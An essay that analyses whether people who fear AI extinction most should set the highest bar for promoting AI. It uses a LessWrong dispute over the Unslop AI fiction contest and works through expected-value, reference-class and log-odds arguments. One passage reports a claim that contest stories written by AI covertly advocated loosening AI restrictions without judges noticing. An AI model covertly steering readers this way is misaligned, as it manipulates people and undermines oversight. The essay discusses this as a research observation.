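# Should those who judge a risk most serious face the highest bar for adding to it?

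## The principle and the dispute that gave rise to it

Some people who warn that artificial intelligence could kill everyone also pay for it, praise it, invest in it or build it. The best-known case is from May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it while running companies that were trying to make AI more capable. A more ordinary case is a person who tells friends that AI may end the world and then recommends a chatbot to them.

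Anyone who finds this odd is probably assuming that whoever thinks a risk most serious should set the highest bar for adding to it. This principle sounds almost obvious, and it applies as well to carbon emissions, or any other danger that many people build up together, as it does to AI. But its recent wording comes from an argument about AI that a user writing as DanielW began in 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where many members expect advanced AI to be extremely dangerous.

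### DanielW's question

DanielW asked why so many leading voices on AI risk also invest in large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) and in the businesses that depend on them. He had not yet heard a satisfactory answer. He argued that investing in a technology encourages its development and divesting discourages it. Someone who thinks the development undesirable on the whole should therefore divest and invest as little as possible, except where the benefits exceed the risks.

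He drew an analogy with fossil fuels. He granted that one person's use of coal or petrol has a minimal effect on the climate, but argued that many refusals together make fossil fuels less profitable and the alternatives more attractive. He did not ask climate activists to live without fossil fuels, and he would not much blame a critic of carbon emissions who enjoyed a coal-grilled steak at home. But he could not understand an activist who ran a public contest for the best coal-grilled steak and promoted the uses of coal power. He thought that some people who fear AI were doing something equivalent.

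His example was the Unslop contest for fiction written by AI ("slop" is slang for poor machine-made text). The contest was announced early in 2026, so the argument cannot be older than that. *Open Thread 426*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, advertised a $10,000 prize, free computing for every entry and a deadline of April 1. A company called Hyperstition AI organised the contest. One backer was Gwern Branwen, a widely read essayist on AI who usually goes by his first name, and the *‘fiction by AI’ tag* page on his website credits "Hyperstition AI Unslop Contest" to Silverbook and Gwern.

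Rachel Horst, an educator who reached the semi-finals, described the rules in *Machining Friction* (2026). The organisers wrote in their call that "AI fiction sucks" and asked applicants for a theory of how to fix it. After two rounds of cuts, the first of which eliminated a hundred people, they offered to buy each remaining entrant a Claude Max subscription, a paid plan for Anthropic's model, or access to another model if the entrant preferred. Entrants then had until April 30 to build a system that would write a short story with no human editing afterwards. So the contest, which was public and offered a prize, did send some money to leading AI companies.

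Gwern's *‘Unslop AI fiction contest’ directory* contains six finalists' files dated June 6. After starting to read the results, the critic behind the literary blog *The Common Reader* wrote in *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* that the work was not slop, but "not especially good" either, which is true of much human fiction. Gwern said he was not upset to have spent time on the best entries, and that careful editing might make them worth rereading.

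The organiser had a safety purpose, which complicates the comparison with coal. The text that language models learn from includes stories in which AI turns on its makers, and Hyperstition AI wants to add stories in which it doesn't. In a progress report on LessWrong, Aaron, who runs the project, offered researchers 500 novel-length retellings of classics, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a helpful and harmless AI assistant. He wrote that people at AI laboratories were already experimenting with training on the company's output. Horst reports that the collection later grew to 5,000 novels. The contest, Unslop, is less clearly connected to the safety purpose, because it rewarded good prose and nobody has shown that better-written stories make models behave better.

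The contest also produced an unplanned finding, which readers discussed on the forum Hacker News in a thread that the user networked opened under the title *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*. Gwern claims that a large fraction of the stories work as hidden allegories about chatbots. According to Gwern, many of them dwell on the powerlessness of AI systems, some favour loosening their restrictions, and most of the judges did not notice this while reading. One reader then went through "The Tallyman", an example Gwern had named, and could not find the allegory or its moral. If Gwern is right, the contest revealed a way in which models may influence readers without their noticing, which is useful to people who study AI's dangers, regardless of the stories' quality.

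DanielW judged the contest by the benefit of its stories, which he put at "pretty much zero". He argued that people already publish more fiction than anyone could read, and that an ordinary contest would at least give human writers the pleasure of writing. He added that Gwern had argued that people write too much new fiction. His main opponent in the thread answered that several of the organisers were writers, who naturally wondered whether a machine might write something excellent, and that new fiction can carry ideas nobody has expressed before. The opponent also guessed that the contest had caused only a few thousand dollars of spending on AI. An act that promotes a dangerous technology only slightly should need only a small benefit to justify it.

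DanielW accepted that a smaller push needs less benefit to justify it. He still thought it antisocial to increase a shared danger to satisfy one's own curiosity. He also thought the money was the smaller part of the effect, because a public contest makes AI look appealing, and a popular, profitable industry is harder to regulate.

### Who shuns AI and who promotes it

More broadly, DanielW noticed that many popular critics of AI doubt that it will cause human extinction. They object to lost jobs, worse art, or the loss of something human they find hard to define. Contrary to what he would have expected, these critics avoid AI products and urge others to do the same, while some of the people who give extinction the highest odds are among the keenest promoters of new uses.

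The first half of the pattern is easy to find in the literary world. The Argument's *The literary world is sleepwalking into an AI disaster* describes writers' circles in which people who hate AI refuse to use it, including one friend of the author who won't even hear about other people using it. The author thinks this is a mistake, because people who never try AI end up badly wrong about what it can do. The evidence for the second half is weaker. DanielW relied on his impression of certain prominent people, not a survey. When another user pointed out that many of those worried about AI hold no such investments, or have sold them, he agreed that he had not meant a universal claim. He also said he knew too little about Gwern's own business to include it in the charge. A few prominent cases are enough to raise the question, but they can't establish that fear of extinction and enthusiasm for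 AI generally go together.

DanielW put the principle into words late in the argument. His opponent had suspected him of relying on a moral rule that would condemn promoting AI whatever the costs and benefits. DanielW denied this, saying he was reasoning about consequences throughout, and restated his case as an inference that if AI development as a whole is harmful, each contribution to it is suspect by default. The opponent agreed with the inference but called it very weak, because people usually know more about an act than that it contributes to AI. DanielW conceded that it was weak but said the default still generalises: people who find the aggregate risk most serious should, if they are rational, have "the highest threshold for engaging in any behavior increasing that risk".

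### Totals, single acts and probabilities

An *aggregate risk* is a danger produced by many people's actions. Global warming is the standard case, since no single journey or power station causes it. DanielW argued that an authority controlling all use of fossil fuels, or the whole AI industry, could permit the worthwhile uses and stop well short of catastrophe. Because no such authority exists, he concluded that every use adds to the danger. He recognised that burning coal adds carbon dioxide to the air directly, whereas buying an AI product adds revenue, which may fund further development or attract other investors.

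A *marginal action* is one further act, judged by the difference it makes given what everyone else does. Judging the Unslop contest this way means comparing the world with the contest to the world without it. Nearly all of the AI industry exists in both, so it drops out of the comparison. The difference may be a few subscriptions, some publicity, a set of short stories and whatever the organisers learned.

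*Expected value* is the usual tool for weighing such a difference when the outcome is uncertain. It is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A bet that pays $10 on heads and costs $4 on tails has an expected value of half of $10 minus half of $4, or $3. The average gain over many tosses comes close to $3, though no single toss pays that amount.

People who argue about AI apply the same arithmetic to extinction, and they have a half-joking name for the probability that goes into it. A person's *p(doom)* is that person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. For the sake of illustration DanielW set p(doom) at about one in eight. With eight billion people alive, that comes to a billion expected deaths:

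1/8 × 8,000,000,000 = 1,000,000,000.

That number describes the total danger. To assess a marginal action one needs a different probability, namely the amount by which the act changes the chance of catastrophe. Write Δp for that change, L for the loss if the catastrophe happens, and B for the act's benefit in the same units. Leaving aside any other costs, the expected value of the act is

B − Δp × L.

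Suppose L is eight billion deaths. An act that raised the probability of extinction by one in a billion would then cause eight expected deaths, far too many to justify a short story. At one in a trillion, it would cause less than a hundredth of an expected death. Neither probability is an estimate for the writing contest. But two people who agree that extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and even agree on p(doom), can still disagree about whether to hold the contest if they differ on how much it would raise the risk.

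The last term, *the bar*, stands for DanielW's "threshold". It can mean how much benefit an act must bring before a person may add to a risk, or how strong the evidence for the act must be. DanielW used both senses. At one point he required "a pretty large benefit", and at another he wanted people to be somewhat risk-averse about the calculation itself, which concerns how sure they should be. One requirement can be strict when the other is not, as when a doctor requires strong evidence for a treatment that promises only a modest improvement.

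### Three ways to read the principle

DanielW's comments contain at least three versions of the principle, and he switched between them without saying so. A defence of one version is not a defence of the others.

Sometimes DanielW was testing whether people's conduct fits their own beliefs. He stressed that he was not offering his own estimate of how much harm the contest did. He complained that people who take AI risk more seriously ought to be more inclined to find such a contest harmful, yet some of them appear to be less so. Read this way, the principle is a *test of consistency*, and a critic can apply it while thinking the fear of extinction absurd. To defend it, the critic has to show that a belief about the total risk commits a person to a belief about the single act, given that person's other beliefs. Another user suggested, for example, that the people who puzzled DanielW regard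 AI and fossil fuels as excellent things with one catastrophic flaw, which calls for measures aimed at the flaw and not for general abstinence. Even if the charge of inconsistency succeeds, the person might resolve it either by no longer promoting AI or by deciding that their p(doom) was too high.

At other times DanielW was making a *moral demand* that other people may press. He wrote that society should frown on conduct that endangers outsiders, though it need not always prohibit it, and that the worse someone thinks the danger is, the more that person should take part in discouraging it. Consistency is not enough to meet this demand, because someone who sincerely gives extinction a probability of zero can act consistently and still endanger others. The moral version therefore needs an account of what people owe to those on whom they impose small risks. It also needs a reason why the bar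 should follow the agent's own estimate, since that seems to set the lowest bar for whoever has worried least. Because the demand comes from other people, it also raises the questions of who may make it and whether a warning deserves less attention, or only less respect, when the person giving it ignores it.

Under questioning, DanielW retreated to a version of the principle that is only a *presumption*, a default verdict on an act that stands until specific information overturns it. Someone who thinks AI development is harmful on the whole, and who knows only that an act promotes AI, should start by assuming that the act is harmful too. Applying it doesn't mean accusing anyone of incoherence or wrongdoing, and a person can hold the presumption about an act and then properly perform it after looking into the details. Its defenders have to say which acts belong together. The Unslop contest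 was a purchase from AI companies, a literary prize and an experiment on how models write, and a person might expect good from one of those groups of acts and harm from another. They also have to say how much information is enough to overturn the presumption. The organisers of a contest know what they are buying, roughly what it costs and what they hope to learn, and DanielW's opponent thought that such ordinary knowledge would usually settle the matter without the presumption.

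## From a harmful total to a presumption against one act

DanielW derived his presumption from the total. Late in the thread he set the argument out in numbered steps, of which these do the work:

1. If AI development as a whole has a negative expected value, the average contribution to it has a negative expected value.
2. If the average contribution has a negative expected value, so does any contribution about which a person knows nothing more.
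3. A person should therefore be sceptical of any given contribution, and more sceptical the worse they think the total is.

Suppose the values of N acts add up to a total U (they may not, since the effect of one act may depend on how many others there are). The average value of an act is then U/N, which is negative if U is negative. For the same number of acts, a total twice as bad gives an average twice as bad, which is why DanielW wanted scepticism to grow with the risk.

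The second step is valid for an act drawn at random. Each act has a 1/N chance of being the one drawn, so the expected value of the draw is

(1/N) × u₁ + (1/N) × u₂ + … + (1/N) × u_N = U/N,

where u₁ is the value of the first act, u₂ that of the next, and so on. Someone who knows only that an act promotes AI is in much the same position as someone drawing blind. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning, from a class to one of its members, direct inference. *Two Problems of Direct Inference* gives the example of a neighbour's dog, Flint, who has a 5% chance of having fleas if all one knows is that 5% of dogs have them. Insurers, weather forecasters and doctors reason this way all the time.

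The average can be negative even when most of the acts do good. Imagine 1,000 acts, of which 10 are worth −1,000 each and the other 990 are worth +1 each. The total is −9,010 and the average is −9.01, so picking an act at random is a bad bet, even though 99 in 100 do a little good. If the harmful acts were ten times worse, the average would fall to −99.01, but the chance of picking one would still be 1 in 100. The scepticism in the third step therefore has to mean thinking that the act is not worth the gamble until one knows more about it, rather than thinking that it is probably harmful.

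### When a person knows more

Usually people do know more, and DanielW's opponent thought this answered the question that began the thread. He wrote that people who worry about AI sometimes support it because "they know the details of the particular actions they're taking" and judge those actions worthwhile. He added that this was the ideal and that many people act for bad reasons. He was right mathematically, because the average over the whole set doesn't determine the average over part of it. Anyone who knows that an act is among the 990 should value it at +1, however bad the other ten are.

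DanielW conceded that the default is weak. His opponent had paraphrased the principle as a presumption against an act "absent a really good reason", and DanielW asked to drop those words because he meant a starting assumption, not a strong recommendation. Any information that makes the expected value positive is therefore enough to overturn the presumption.

This fits the account in *A theory of presumption for everyday argumentation*, on which a presumption shifts the burden of proof in a dialogue and is only as strong as its foundation. The presumption of innocence rests partly on how bad it is to punish an innocent person, so a juror should keep to it even if most defendants are guilty. DanielW's presumption, however, rests only on an average, and a better estimate of the particular act replaces that average.

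His opponent suspected that he was really relying on a stronger argument, which the opponent phrased as "Come on, there's no way you have enough information" to know that the act is worthwhile. The opponent answered by discussing the numbers, but the argument has more merit than he allowed. If the total is negative, some contributions must be harmful. Yet nearly everyone who contributes to AI knows the details of what they are doing, and presumably most of them think it is fine. If they all think so and the total is still negative, some of them are wrong. Knowing the details is therefore not enough, and one also has to ask how often people who know the details misjudge them.

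### How good the evidence must be

The thousand acts can show how much this matters. Suppose someone has a test that tells harmful acts from harmless ones and is right 99% of the time, whichever kind of act it is. On average it clears 980.1 of the 990 harmless acts and 0.1 of the 10 harmful ones. The expected value of an act that passes is

(980.1 × 1 − 0.1 × 1,000) / 980.2 ≈ +0.90.

That is nearly as good as knowing for certain that the act is harmless. Now suppose the test is right only 90% of the time. It clears 891 harmless acts and one harmful act, and the expected value becomes

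(891 × 1 − 1 × 1,000) / 892 ≈ −0.12.

A person with the weaker test has learned a lot, since only one cleared act in 892 is harmful, but should still refuse. Finally, go back to the 99% test and make the harmful acts ten times worse:

(980.1 × 1 − 0.1 × 10,000) / 980.2 ≈ −0.02.

The test is as accurate as before and clears the same acts, but it is no longer good enough for someone who thinks the harmful acts are worth −10,000 each instead of −1,000.

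The test does better than break even only if the odds that it is right exceed the ratio of the total harm to the total benefit. That ratio starts at 10,000 to 990, or about 10 to 1, so the test must be right about 91% of the time. Each time the harm grows tenfold, the highest acceptable error rate falls to about a tenth of what it was.

| Value of each harmful act | Average of all 1,000 acts | Average of acts cleared by the 99% test | Accuracy needed to break even |
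|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | −9.01 | +0.90 | 91.0% |
| −10,000 | −99.01 | −0.02 | 99.02% |
| −100,000 | −999.01 | −9.20 | 99.90% |

The sound part of DanielW's principle is that, other things being equal, the more someone fears the harmful acts, the better the evidence they need that their own act isn't one of them. The bar here is a standard of evidence, and the claim doesn't depend on a moral rule against promoting AI.

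The philosopher Huw Price has defended a similar rule for public debate. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was criticising a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday. The title refers to a low bar for taking a risk seriously, which, Price points out, means a very high bar for anyone who wants to set the risk aside.

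Price takes part of his reasoning from another philosopher, Heather Douglas, who observed that institutions choose which mistakes to avoid. An emergency room puts up with many false alarms so as not to send home a patient who is having a heart attack. A criminal court lets some guilty people go so as not to convict the innocent. A worried person can likewise meet the higher standard without becoming a better judge all round. Imagine a stricter test that wrongly rejects 30% of the harmless acts but clears only one harmful act in a thousand. Even if harmful acts are worth −10,000 each, the acts it clears are worth about +0.86 on average:

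(693 × 1 − 0.01 × 10,000) / 693.01 ≈ +0.86.

The presumption would also prevent 297 harmless acts. That isn't much to give up if they are writing contests, but it might be if some of them are medical research.

One worry is that a rule like this would forbid almost anything, provided someone describes a large enough catastrophe. Price compares this worry to NASA's response in 1986, when engineers advised against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in the cold and a manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. The shuttle exploded after launch, killing its crew of seven. Price grants that the worry is reasonable but thinks it has little bearing on AI, because experts' estimates of the probability of disaster are far from tiny. That is a good answer for AI as a whole, but not for a single act that may barely raise p(doom).

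Anyone who thinks the effect of an act is that small should ask how far to trust their own reasoning. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument's being sound, the full probability is

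P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never merit retraction.

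They also explain why this matters mostly when the stakes are high. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths calls for more thought, unlike the same extra chance of a house fire. They suggest looking for a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

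This reasoning carries over to single acts only in part. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that a flawed argument might just as well have overstated the risk. They reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, the true probability can be much higher but barely lower. That holds for the probability of a catastrophe, which can't be negative, but not for the change in probability that one act makes, because an act can also lower the risk. If the Unslop organisers misjudged the effect of their contest, they may have made AI more popular than they expected, or helped researchers notice hidden messages in fiction written by AI. Doubt about the size of the effect doesn't show which way they were wrong. DanielW's average gives some reason to expect harm, but it is the same weak reason as before.

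The example of the thousand acts also doesn't specify how the harm is spread, which matters more than the accuracy of the test. If someone believes that nearly all the danger comes from training the largest models, the test is whether one is training such a model. The organisers of a writing contest can be nearly certain that they aren't, even if they think extinction very likely. DanielW thought that every purchase and every favourable mention added a little to the danger. In that case, all thousand acts do a little harm, not just ten, and each has to bring enough benefit to make up for it.

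### Which acts belong together

So far we have assumed a fixed set of acts. In practice somebody has to choose the set, and the choice can reverse the verdict. DanielW's opponent remarked that the principle was "quite sensitive to how you group actions into families". This is the *reference class* problem. A reference class is the set of acts in which we place a given act to judge it by the set's average.

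In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) say the problem arises when something belongs to two classes, neither class contains the other, and the two give different probabilities. Their main example, from the philosopher Renée Bolinger, is a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 10 of whom paid. Ten of the spectators were boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only spectator who is both a scout and a Canadian. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% if we judge him as a spectator, 10% as a scout and about 33% as a Canadian.

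The numbers in this example prove that Alfred paid, although each of the three classes left some doubt. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which makes eleven, but only ten people paid altogether. Somebody must have been counted twice, and only Alfred could have been. The example still shows that classes can conflict, but also that combining the information can be better than choosing a class.

Roth and Tolbert also tell a story about the historian John Hope Franklin. He was walking through the Cosmos Club in Washington, where he was a member, when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black, and few of its members were. But all the attendants wore uniforms, as Franklin told her, and he wasn't wearing one. She had judged him by a group he belonged to when his clothes were much better evidence. DanielW's opponent thought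 that objecting to a contest merely because it promotes AI was the same general kind of mistake, though far less insulting.

Another danger is that people will choose a reference class to get the result they want. *By what metric do you judge a reference class*, a post on an online forum, observes that they can almost always find one. The Unslop contest fits several classes, so both its critics and its organisers could do this.

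#### Hugging and pandemics

DanielW's opponent tried to show the problem with the principle by applying it to something nobody wants to condemn. He asked DanielW to name an everyday act of compassion he wholeheartedly endorsed, and DanielW suggested hugging a loved one, holding a door for a stranger or giving a dollar to charity. The opponent then invented a character who opposed hugging in DanielW's own words. The character argued that hugs encourage close contact, close contact spreads disease, and pandemics are catastrophic, so people should see hugging as "inherently negative" and do it only when the benefits clearly outweigh the harms, and that a moment's comfort would not be enough.

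DanielW rejected the argument's premise because he didn't believe human contact did more harm than good overall. He said he might believe it during a major pandemic, when he did avoid contact and thought it antisocial to hold parties. His opponent replied that after SARS, MERS and COVID another coronavirus was surely coming, and it might be deadly enough to outweigh ten years of hugs, so perhaps people should avoid all contact that isn't medically necessary until there are vaccines against the whole family of viruses. DanielW agreed that anyone who thought the danger was that great should minimise contact, but he didn't think it was.

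This successfully defends the numbered argument, which starts from a total that is negative after counting the benefits. A risk of catastrophe alone doesn't make the total negative. But earlier in the thread, DanielW argued that encouraging AI is inherently negative simply because it poses a substantial, catastrophic risk. The hugging example shows that this inference doesn't work.

Even in a pandemic, "human contact" is too broad a category to be much use in judging a particular act. A couple who share a bed add almost nothing to the spread of disease by hugging, while a guest at a crowded party may add a good deal. People who fear the disease more have more reason to learn which kinds of contact add to its spread and which add very little.

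#### All emissions and extra emissions

The opponent's next example was carbon. If everyone stopped emitting it today, there would soon be a famine, which he thought would be worse than global warming. The set of all future emissions is therefore worth having, and the principle gives no reason to avoid any of them. But the set of extra emissions, beyond those people were going to produce anyway in daily life, is probably harmful, so the principle counts against each of those. He wondered which set would include a career in oil drilling that someone was already planning.

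DanielW said this was the wrong comparison, because nobody is choosing between the present level of emissions and none. Future emissions might reach many different levels, each with some probability. To find the expected value one multiplies the value of each level by its probability and adds up the results:

expected value = Σ P(j) × V(j),

where j is a level of emissions, P(j) its probability and V(j) the expected value of its consequences. He thought nearly all the probability lay well above the safe levels and hardly any lay where cutting emissions would cause famine. One person's choices nudge the probabilities slightly towards higher or lower levels.

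This argument is different from the one about averages, and better. His formula gives the value of the whole uncertain future, whereas the value of a nudge depends on whether a little more carbon makes that future better or worse. The two values can have opposite signs. Six units of emissions might be worth 24 in all, because they keep people fed, while a seventh unit brings the total down to 21. The average of the first six units is then +4, and the value of the next one is −3. Someone who reasoned from the average would wrongly approve of burning more. DanielW's view of fossil fuels is easy to defend if it rests on the effect of a little more carbon, but that defense doesn't use the average of the class.

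#### Google Translate in 2017

The opponent's last example was about himself. He said he would happily give up the whole deep learning revolution, the advances that led to today's AI, to be rid of the risk of extinction. So he accepted that its total effect was negative. It seemed to follow that he should not have praised Google Translate in 2017.

In his next comment DanielW addressed the emissions and the coronaviruses but not Google Translate. His earlier reply about hugging would not have worked here, because his opponent had already granted that the total was bad. He could have said that the default is weak and that anyone praising a translation service knows enough to set it aside, since the service helps people understand one another and praising it to a friend won't change Google's budget. But most people who use a chatbot today know as much about what they are doing, so the presumption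 would then hardly apply to ordinary users. Alternatively, he could have accepted the conclusion, arguing that enthusiasm for harmless products brought in the money and talent that later built dangerous ones. That may be true, but it needs evidence about how praise affects investment.

This second reply suggests the best defence of DanielW's choice of class. Being Canadian doesn't cause anyone to pay for a rodeo, whereas promoting AI is supposed to cause harm by bringing in money and making the industry harder to regulate. A class of acts that cause harm in the same way is less arbitrary than a class of acts that merely have something in common, and calling the contest a literary prize doesn't change how it would cause harm. But we still need the details of a particular act to know how much harm it does.

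### The T-shirt

Some of DanielW's phrases suggest that he wanted more than a starting assumption. To test this, his opponent imagined somebody going to the laundry room in the middle of the night whose last clean shirt has an AI company's logo on it. There is a small chance that a neighbour will see the logo and think slightly better of the company. The opponent thought wearing the shirt was obviously all right.

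DanielW agreed that the size of the effect matters, but said there was a massive difference between actively encouraging the use of AI and wearing a shirt out of laziness. If he meant that a public endorsement reaches more people, as in his example of the activist and the coal-grilled steak, then the difference is still one of size. If he meant that the intention makes the endorsement worse whatever its effects, he had stopped reasoning purely about consequences. His opponent thought he had, and cited phrases of his such as "default to avoiding" and "There is no amount that doesn't contribute". DanielW insisted that they were only rules of thumb for estimating harm.

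The phrase "inherently negative" can be read in both ways. It may mean only that any increase in the risk counts against an act. Δp × L is then always subtracted from B, and wearing the shirt is fine if the benefit of clean clothes is greater than the tiny amount subtracted. Or it may mean that promoting AI is wrong in itself, so that the person in the laundry room needs an excuse even when B − Δp × L is positive.

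DanielW's demand that benefits *clearly* outweigh harms doesn't need the stronger reading. His opponent accepted something like it, since he would allow indirect encouragement of AI whenever the benefits outweighed the harms, but direct encouragement only when they clearly did. The thousand acts show why a person who cares only about consequences might want such a margin. When a test sometimes clears a very harmful act, a good result isn't enough, and the margin protects against mistakes. It should be larger when a mistake could do more harm. A company deciding whether to train a more powerful model should want a wide margin, because a mistake could be very bad. The person in the laundry room needs hardly any, whatever their p(doom), because they could misjudge everything about the neighbour and still do almost no harm.

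## How the required benefit changes with the estimate of risk

DanielW thought that, for acts with larger effects than wearing a T-shirt, the bar should rise with a person's fear. Here the bar means the benefit an act must bring, which has to exceed Δp × L, the added chance of catastrophe times the loss. Because p(doom) isn't in this formula, someone who puts it at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% should demand the same benefit from an act if they agree about Δp and L. A higher p(doom) can change the verdict only indirectly, by changing Δp, L, or the good the act can do.

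### How far a small push moves the probability

Suppose an AI company releases a tool that might help a terrorist design a virus, and two people agree that this adds one in a billion to the chance of extinction. One of them also expects AI systems to escape human control. That fear is no reason to think the virus more likely, so both should require the same benefit from the tool. If extinction would kill 8 billion people, that benefit is 8 lives saved. In this *fixed model*, the required benefit does not depend on a person's estimate of other risks. The model is at best an approximation, because the virus makes a difference only if nothing else kills everyone. Someone who thinks there is only a one in ten chance of avoiding every other catastrophe should put the expected loss at 0.8 lives.

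DanielW had a different picture. He started from his total of a billion expected deaths and reckoned that anyone responsible for a hundred-millionth of AI development should expect to cause about ten of them. On this *share model*, an act adds a fixed fraction s of whatever the risk already is:

Δp = s × p.

In other words, a fraction s of the futures in which AI kills everyone would have turned out all right without the act. If s stays the same, doubling p(doom) doubles the bar, as DanielW's principle requires.

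*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a reason to doubt that s stays the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the non-profit and is one of the most pessimistic and best-known writers on AI risk, wrote it as a dialogue in which Amber, an investor, asks Coral, a security expert, to help a careless drone company. Amber thinks that raising the company's chance of building a secure system from 0% to 10% would be well worth the effort. Coral replies that effort doesn't add percentage points like that. Good advice might improve the odds against success from 1,000,000:1 to 200,000:1, and the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. If the company had started with a 15% chance, it would make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%.

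Coral was talking about success, but the same reasoning applies to catastrophe. Doubling the odds of catastrophe takes a probability of 1% to about 2%, and 50% to about 67%. It takes 99% only to about 99.5%. The *log-odds* of catastrophe are the logarithm of p/(1−p), and on that scale all three pushes are the same size. For a very small push e, the change in probability is approximately

Δp ≈ e × p × (1 − p),

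which is largest when p is one half. On this *log-odds model*, the bar rises with p(doom) up to 50% and then falls.

The table gives the benefit required, in lives, when L is 8 billion lives and both s and e are one in a billion.

| p(doom) | Share model | Log-odds model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 7.92 | 0.08 |

When p(doom) is 10% or less, the share and log-odds models set nearly the same bar. At 99%, the share model's bar is a hundred times higher, because the models make different assumptions about how many catastrophes depend on the act. If ten companies are each likely to build something lethal, stopping one may change nothing, and a single purchase from that company is even less likely to matter. Someone nearly certain of catastrophe usually thinks it could happen in many ways, so forgoing the act would prevent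 few of the catastrophes they fear.

The low bar near certainty doesn't depend on using log-odds. Suppose AI development is a long series of steps, each with its own small chance of killing everyone, and an act makes the series one-billionth longer. The act causes about 2.8 expected deaths if the whole series has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, but only about 0.37 if the chance is 99%, because everyone would probably be dead before the extra step. The bar is highest when p(doom) is about 63%.

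DanielW's principle can therefore fail for the people it seems to fit best, because someone who puts the risk at 99% may properly require less benefit from an act than someone who puts it at 50%. But the pessimist should be careful with this conclusion, since it depends on the 99% being right. Ord and colleagues' advice about flawed arguments applies here. If the pessimist allows a one in ten chance that their reasoning is wrong and the real risk is 50%, the required benefit rises from 0.08 lives to about 0.27, and most of the 0.27 comes from the possibility that they are wrong.

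Doubt can also lower the bar. Someone's p(doom) might be 50% because they can't decide between two theories, one that gives catastrophe a 1% chance and one that gives it a 99% chance. Under either theory, a push of one in a billion causes 0.08 expected deaths, so their bar is 0.08 lives rather than the 2 lives in the table. Two people can therefore give the same p(doom) and need quite different benefits, so critics can't infer a person's bar from p(doom) alone.

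The table also assumes that everyone agrees on s and e, which they don't. Raising p(doom) from 10% to 90% multiplies the share model's bar by nine, but people could easily disagree by a factor of a thousand about how much a writing contest matters to the future of AI. That disagreement would affect the bar far more than the difference in their estimates of p(doom).

### Counting in "dignity"

The log-odds model is discouraging for near-certain pessimists, because it implies that they can do little good as well as little harm, at least as measured in expected lives. Yudkowsky proposed a different measure. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that on April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Under his definition, humanity earns dignity by improving the log-odds of its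 survival, and an act that doubles a tiny chance of survival earns one unit, however tiny the chance was.

Someone who counts this way can't excuse an act by saying that everyone is doomed anyway. An act that halves the odds of survival loses one unit of dignity whether those odds were even or a million to one against. The pessimist's bar no longer falls as they become more certain of doom, but it doesn't rise either, so the measure doesn't support the claim that the most frightened should have the highest bar.

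Maximising dignity as a goal in itself leads to some strange choices. For example, humanity might have to choose between a guaranteed 0.5% chance of survival and a coin toss between a 0.1% chance and a 1% chance. The toss is better for survival, since it gives a 0.55% chance on average. But its average log-odds correspond to a probability of about 0.32%, so someone maximising dignity would turn it down and accept a greater risk of extinction.

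The best defence of the measure is that improvements build on each other. Starting from a 0.1% chance of survival, ten successive doublings of the odds bring it to about 51%. The first adds a tenth of a percentage point and the last adds about 17 points, but the last depends on the nine before it. A person who expects many more chances to help is right to value the early doublings. But they should also have included those later chances in their p(doom), and if they did, the table already gives the right number of lives lost.

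Yudkowsky said he had fought hardest when survival looked closer to an even chance, and that he was now trying a little less hard. That is how someone guided by the log-odds *model* would behave, rather than someone who valued every unit of dignity equally. Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, was willing to grant the goal of maximising the log-odds of survival, but found the talk of dying depressing and doubted that it would help him pursue that goal. Measuring progress in dignity may be most useful as a way to keep people working when the expected number of lives saved looks hopelessly small. But to decide how good a short story must be to justify a given loss of dignity, they have to convert dignity back into lives, which brings back the factor p × (1 − p).

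### How much there is to lose

So far L has been 8 billion lives, the people alive today. For someone who also counts 8 trillion people who might live later, every number in the table is about a thousand times larger. On the share model, that person needs a benefit of about 80 lives at a p(doom) of 1%, while someone who counts only the living needs 7.92 at 99%. Whether people count future generations can therefore affect the bar far more than their p(doom) does.

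Fear can also shrink L. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that pessimism about humanity's chances greatly reduces the value of lowering the risk. This sounds backwards, but a simple case shows how it works. Suppose humanity faces the same probability r of extinction in every century, and each century it survives is worth v. If it gets through the present century, it can expect 1/r centuries in all, counting this one. With a risk of 10% that is ten centuries, and with a risk of 50% it is only two. The loss from extinction now is therefore v/r, and on the share model the bar is

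s × r × v/r = s × v.

The optimist and the pessimist should demand exactly the same benefit. The pessimist expects a larger increase in risk (Δp) but also a shorter future to lose, and these two effects cancel out. On the log-odds model, the required benefit is e × (1 − r) × v, which falls as the risk r rises.

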